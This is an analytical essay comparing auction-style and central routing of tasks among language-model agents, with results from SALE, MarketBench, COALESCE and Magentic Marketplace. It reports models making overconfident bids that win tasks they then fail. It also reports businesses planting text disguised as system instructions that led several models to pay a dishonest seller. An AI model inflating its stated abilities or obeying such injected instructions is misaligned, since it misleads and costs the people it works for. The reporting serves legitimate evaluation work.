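An operator with several models would like to use the expensive ones only where they are needed. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, built on Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 753 search and coding tasks grouped by how long each takes a human expert. On tasks that take an expert up to six seconds, the smallest agent's success rate was about 90% of the largest agent's. On tasks that take between 12.5 minutes and an hour, that share was 25% for search and 17% for coding. The largest agent costs about seven times as much per token as the smallest.

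Their system, SALE, assigns a task in five steps:

1. Each agent writes a short plan for the task, which serves as its bid.
2. The program estimates the cost by multiplying the agent's price per token by the length of its plan. Longer plans tend to lead to longer runs and more failures.
3. All four agents, including the plan's writer, score each plan from 0 to 5. The program combines these scores with a measure of how unpredictable the plan's wording is, which earlier research links to more informative plans.
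4. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally.
5. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner see pairs of winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and can revise their own. If a revised plan gets a better result than the provisional winner's, its writer gets the task.

Suppose the large agent's plan for a repair has a cost of 3 and a value of 8, for a total of −5. The small agent's plan has a cost of 0.5 and a value of 5, for a total of −4.5, so the large agent wins provisionally. The small agent then looks at past plans and adds a step to reproduce the fault before fixing it. If this raises the value of its plan to 6, its total falls to −5.5 and it wins the repair.

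Alazraki and colleagues used separate training tasks to set the weights in the formula and to train four existing routers for comparison. Willingness-to-Pay looks up how the models did on similar tasks, CARROT predicts each model's cost and accuracy, and TensorOpera Router predicts the best model from the task description. FrugalGPT runs one model after another until a checker accepts the answer.

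| | Search: success | Search: price per million tokens | Coding: success | Coding: price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| SALE | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| SALE without memory | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Willingness-to-Pay | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| CARROT | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TensorOpera Router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
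| FrugalGPT | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |

SALE was more accurate than every router. Only Willingness-to-Pay was cheaper on coding, and it was 11 points less accurate. Most of SALE's improvement over the largest agent came without the memory, which added only 0.9 of the 3.5 points on search and 1.2 of the 2.7 on coding. A plan shows how an agent has understood a particular task, while the three routers that choose in advance use only the task's description. Performance fell when Alazraki and colleagues removed single terms from the formula, left out the agents' scores for their own plans, or used a smaller jury.

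Alazraki and colleagues calculated how much each agent contributed to the system's performance, counting both its work on the jury and the tasks it carried out. When the system ran without the memory, the largest agent contributed the most at every level of difficulty, even where another agent won more often. An operator that dropped the largest agent to save money would also lose its judgment on the jury.

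The cost savings are less certain than the accuracy gains. The reported cuts in spending, 42% for search and 25% for coding, equal the falls in the average price per token. If the cheaper agents need more tokens for the same task, the operator saves less. Writing and scoring the plans has little effect on the savings, since it took less than 1% of the total computing cost. The tests also used one family of small models, in which a larger model is nearly always better, so they don't cover the choice among leading models with different strengths.

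By the four questions above, SALE is a router. The estimates come from the jury and the formula, the operator pays for everything, and agents receive no payment and can't refuse a task. Fradkin and Krishnan object that it is not literally a market, because the agents don't price their own chance of success and cost under rules that reward honesty. Alazraki and colleagues justify the word "auction" by citing research on scoring auctions such as Che's. Buyers in Che's auctions also rank offers with a formula, but the suppliers name their own prices and the winner gets paid.

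Whether SALE is called an auction doesn't matter to an operator that owns all the agents. It would matter if the agents had different owners, because SALE would then be easy to exploit. Every bidder sits on the jury, so each owner could have its agent score rival plans zero. The memory records which plans won, but not whether they led to a correct result, so an owner could also train a weak agent to write plans that the jury scores highly.

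### MarketBench's live trial

Fradkin and Krishnan tested bidding on the 50 software repairs that all six of their models had attempted. For each repair, every model had to state the payment it wanted, its chance of success (p) and a completion time. A program then calculated

score = p × (value of the task − payment) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

Every task was worth 90 credits. The model with the highest positive score got one chance to submit a correction and could not run tests first. If it failed, a different model got a second and final attempt. The models made the estimates here, but they could not decline to bid, and the operator paid for all the computing. Fradkin and Krishnan call the system market-like and not a real market.

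With bidding, the models solved 29 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5.2 alone, also with two attempts per task, solved 24. Bidding solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 missed and missed 6 that GPT-5.2 solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in three. Bidding also used a third more tokens, 5.82 million against 4.37 million, because several models read each task before one of them started work. It used 10% more tokens per solved task.

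Even a real improvement could have come from either of two sources. The bids may have sent tasks to the right models, or it may simply have helped to have six models and to give a failed task to a different one. To separate these, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the bidding with a central router. This was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks, the list of models, hints about their costs and summaries of their reputations, and then made the assignments. They kept everything else the same and ran the bidding version again:

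| | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Bidding, first run | 29 |
| Bidding, second run | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Bidding, with each model shown its own record | 28 |

Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the gain in the first run came mainly from the variety of models, since the router did at least as well without any bids. This fits their finding that the models' forecasts contained little useful information. But the two bidding runs differed from each other by six tasks under nominally the same conditions, more than either differed from the router. Their average is 26, one fewer than the router. The trial therefore can't show which method is better, and the benefit of variety is only plausible. If the methods disagreed on about a third of tasks, as in the first comparison, a trial would need roughly 260 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference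 of ten percentage points.

The drop in the second run came mostly from Gemini, which won many tasks with overconfident bids and then failed them. The scoring formula favors such bids. Suppose two models both succeed 60% of the time, want 10 credits and cost 5 to run, and the penalty is 20. The model that honestly states 60% scores 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 35. The one that states 95% scores 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 20 − 5 = 70. The formula multiplies the penalty by the model's own stated chance of failure, so the penalty hardly affects the overconfident bid. In the actual trial, raising the stated chance of success from 60% to 95% increased the penalty by only about a third, while the penalty's weight in the formula fell to an eighth of its value at 60%.

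Better tools made a larger difference than either method of assignment. When GPT-5.2 worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with twice the time limit, it solved 35 of the 50 tasks but used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the bidding version. Good forecasts of which tasks need this setup would therefore be very valuable, and more so as agents become more expensive to run.

### COALESCE: outsourcing a task

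An agent can also do a task itself or pay another agent to do it. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing. The client agent estimates the cost of doing the task locally, looks up contractors with suitable skills, and ranks them by price, delay, reliability and security risk. It normally outsources only if the best contractor passes fixed thresholds, but one time in ten it picks a contractor at random to learn what that contractor can do.

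In COALESCE, the contractors don't bid. The client alone chooses one, using their listed prices and its own estimates, so the process is closer to shopping from a catalogue than to an auction.

In 239 simulated runs, outsourcing reduced costs by an average of 41.8%, with the saving falling from 71% with 5 clients to 35% with 50. The simulated agents were probability distributions rather than language models. Bhatt and colleagues also report a saving of 20.3% from 240 tasks with real models, such as analysing financial documents. An earlier run of 35 tasks without the random choices saved 1.9%.

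The 20.3% figure is hard to believe. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while the cheapest contractor charged $0.80, or 40,000 times as much. Doing all 240 tasks locally would have cost less than half a cent. The client outsourced 11.4% of them, about 27 tasks, which at $0.80 or more each would have cost at least $21. The rate of random choices was also 11.4%, which suggests that all the outsourcing came from random choices rather than from the client's ranking. Bhatt and colleagues mention savings of up to 344.4% on single tasks, which is impossible because a saving cannot exceed 100% of the cost. The simulation shows what the method could save if its assumptions held, but the test with real models adds no credible evidence that the method saves money.

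### A reverse auction among model providers

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction that meets all four conditions for a market, at least in theory. Each provider states its chance of success and its cost. The auction chooses and pays the winner by the rules of Porter and colleagues' success-contingent auction, except that the payment depends on whether the buyer's checker accepts the answer, whereas Porter and colleagues assumed that everyone can see whether the work succeeded.

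Chen and colleagues allow for a checker that makes mistakes. A provider then does best to report its chance of being accepted, which may differ from its chance of being right. Suppose providers X and Y have equal costs. X is right half the time but writes so convincingly that the checker accepts 80% of its answers. Y is right 70% of the time, and the checker accepts 70% of its answers. X wins the auction, although the buyer would be better off with Y. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has an upper limit that grows in proportion to the size of the checker's and the providers' errors.

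Chen and colleagues' experiment was less of a market than their theory, because it had no actual providers. For each of 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, they trained a small network to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, and these networks made the bids. The experiment therefore compared these predictors with the ones inside five central routers.

The auction beat all five routers on six benchmarks. Its lead over the best router was between 0.0003 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages quality over a range of costs, so some wins were tiny. To see what private knowledge could add, Chen and colleagues gave the bidders a hint that was 10% the true result. The score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 0.79 to 0.97. When the hint instead came from results on similar past questions, which a provider might really have, no score rose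 by more than 0.02. Private information would be very valuable if providers had it, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

The auction has a practical advantage when new models appear often, because the buyer doesn't have to test each one before using it. The buyer's own computing time also stayed nearly constant as the number of models grew from 3 to 11, while one central router's rose sharply. But the buyer has to send every question to every provider, including those that lose the auction, which a company may not want to do if its questions are confidential.

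### When a language model judges the bids

A formula can rank bids that consist only of numbers. If bids contain written proposals, the manager may be a language model, and its biases in judging text can affect which bid wins.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented customers who wanted, for example, a certain meal at a restaurant with parking. Service agents represented businesses, which had private menus and prices. The assistants searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid for one. Assistants based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they started with the three best matches.

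But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the type of business, assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Even in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 chose among building contractors, it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking the first of several equal offers does no harm, but an assistant that pays before the others arrive can't know whether they are equal.

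Making the manager wait for the deadline, with no early awards of the kind Smith allowed, removes the advantage of speed. The manager may still favour whichever offer comes first on the list, and the evidence on this is mixed:

- When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.
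- *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which shopping agents based on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini picked products from the top half of the page 77% of the time.
- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that, when choosing songs from a list in random order, most language models favoured early positions much less than people did.

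The effect of an offer's position seems to depend on the model and the layout, so an operator should measure it for its own manager. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling the model to ignore the order hardly weakened the effect. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, includes a check for whether a model simply takes the first offer, because its choices would then not show which offer it prefers.

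More choice can also make the decision worse. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. This is a reason to keep call lists short, besides reducing the number of messages.

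Bidders can also influence a manager through their wording. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses claim false awards and customer numbers, warn about rivals, or include text disguised as a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all the payments to the dishonest business.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller can charge by using ordinary sales language. They showed models two equivalent products, changed the wording of one description, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six of the wordings looked equally powerful at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the strongest worked as well on a manager,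 a bidder could charge $4.86 for a repair and still win half the time against an identical rival charging $4. The results may not carry over to task auctions, because the models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are far behind today's leading ones, and hiring a contractor differs from buying a product such as headphones.

A manager can limit these effects by having bidders fill in fixed fields and letting ordinary code compare the numbers. If the manager needs a model to judge the written part, it can wait for all the bids and show the model each pair in both orders. If the model picks whichever bid comes first both times, the manager can treat the pair as a tie. Hiding the bidders' names may also help. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which agents favoured certain providers among tools that did the same job. Code can still add each bidder's track record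 afterwards.

A central router built on a language model has weaknesses similar to an auction's if it reads descriptions that the agents' owners wrote. But an owner writes an agent's description, its Agent Card, once, and the operator has time to check it. In an auction, bidders write new text for every task and can learn from the results which phrases win.

### What deployed products use

Most commercial products appear to assign tasks centrally. Fradkin and Krishnan, citing the developers' pages for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, say that commercial coding agents rely on a central program to assign subtasks, manage tools and decide when to retry. Chen and colleagues report that commercial routers, such as OpenRouter and Requesty, still largely predict each model's performance centrally. Neither paper names a widely used product that assigns work among agents through bids. Both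 groups of researchers argue for auctions, so they have some reason to stress how centralised current products are, but also to mention any successful commercial auction.

Ownership probably explains much of this. A company whose coding product starts several copies of its own model already pays for all of them and can read all their logs. The copies have no private costs to reveal, and paying them would only move money between the company's own accounts.

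Some of the infrastructure for trade between agents with different owners already exists. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an agent pay with a cryptographically signed authorisation from its user. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Like A2A, the protocol would be useful in an auction but doesn't include a way to run one.

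### The case for a single owner with good records

A party that owns all the agents can rely on its records of their past results, so it doesn't need deposits, protection against collusion, or payments that reward honesty. It can also look at the whole queue and keep its best agent free for a hard task about to arrive, while separate bidders see only the tasks on offer.

Central routing relies on records of what each agent does well, which cost money to build but can be reused. Suppose it costs $60 to test an agent properly, so ten agents cost $600. If a bid costs 2 cents to write, ten bids cost 20 cents per task, and bidding costs as much as testing at 3,000 tasks. An owner that handles 30,000 tasks before its agents change would spend $6,000 on bids or $600 on tests. One that handles only 300 would spend $60 on bids, so testing would be worth the $600 only if it led to much better choices.

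Such an owner can still use the most promising part of SALE without payments or a market. It can collect plans from several agents when a task looks unusual and skip this step for routine work.

### The case for many owners with private costs

When agents belong to different companies, the operator of a router can't read their logs or see what they pay for computing. Chen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between information and risk. The router's operator bears the loss when an agent fails, but the agent's provider knows more about whether it will. An auction with payment by results moves that risk to the provider.

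Private costs can also change faster than a router's records. Suppose B's owner has prepaid for computing time that expires at midnight, so a repair that normally costs B $6 costs only $1 tonight. A router using last month's figures gives the repair to A for $4. In a second-price auction, B bids $1, wins, and receives A's bid of $4. The shop pays the same as it would with the router, but the work uses $3 less in resources. If a second owner also has spare computing time tonight, the shop pays less too. A price list could achieve some of this if owners updated it constantly, but it would need a separate price for each kind of task.

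New agents can also enter an auction before anyone has tested them, although a cautious manager would start them on small jobs. Simple rules may be enough. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines auctions in which the winner is paid the price it bid. In theory these can assign tasks badly, but in simulated markets based on real model results, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case. The paper proves better guarantees for markets in which models have similar abilities, or in which bidders can account for how hard a task is for all of them.

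The experiments with SALE, MarketBench and Chen and colleagues' auction did not test bidders with private knowledge. One team controlled all the agents in each experiment, so a central router could in principle have known everything the bidders knew. Bidding has the least to offer in that situation. A fairer trial would recruit agents from separate companies that set their own prices and pay their own computing bills, and compare an auction among them with a router that sees only their public prices and past results. It would need several hundred tasks and more than one run of each method.
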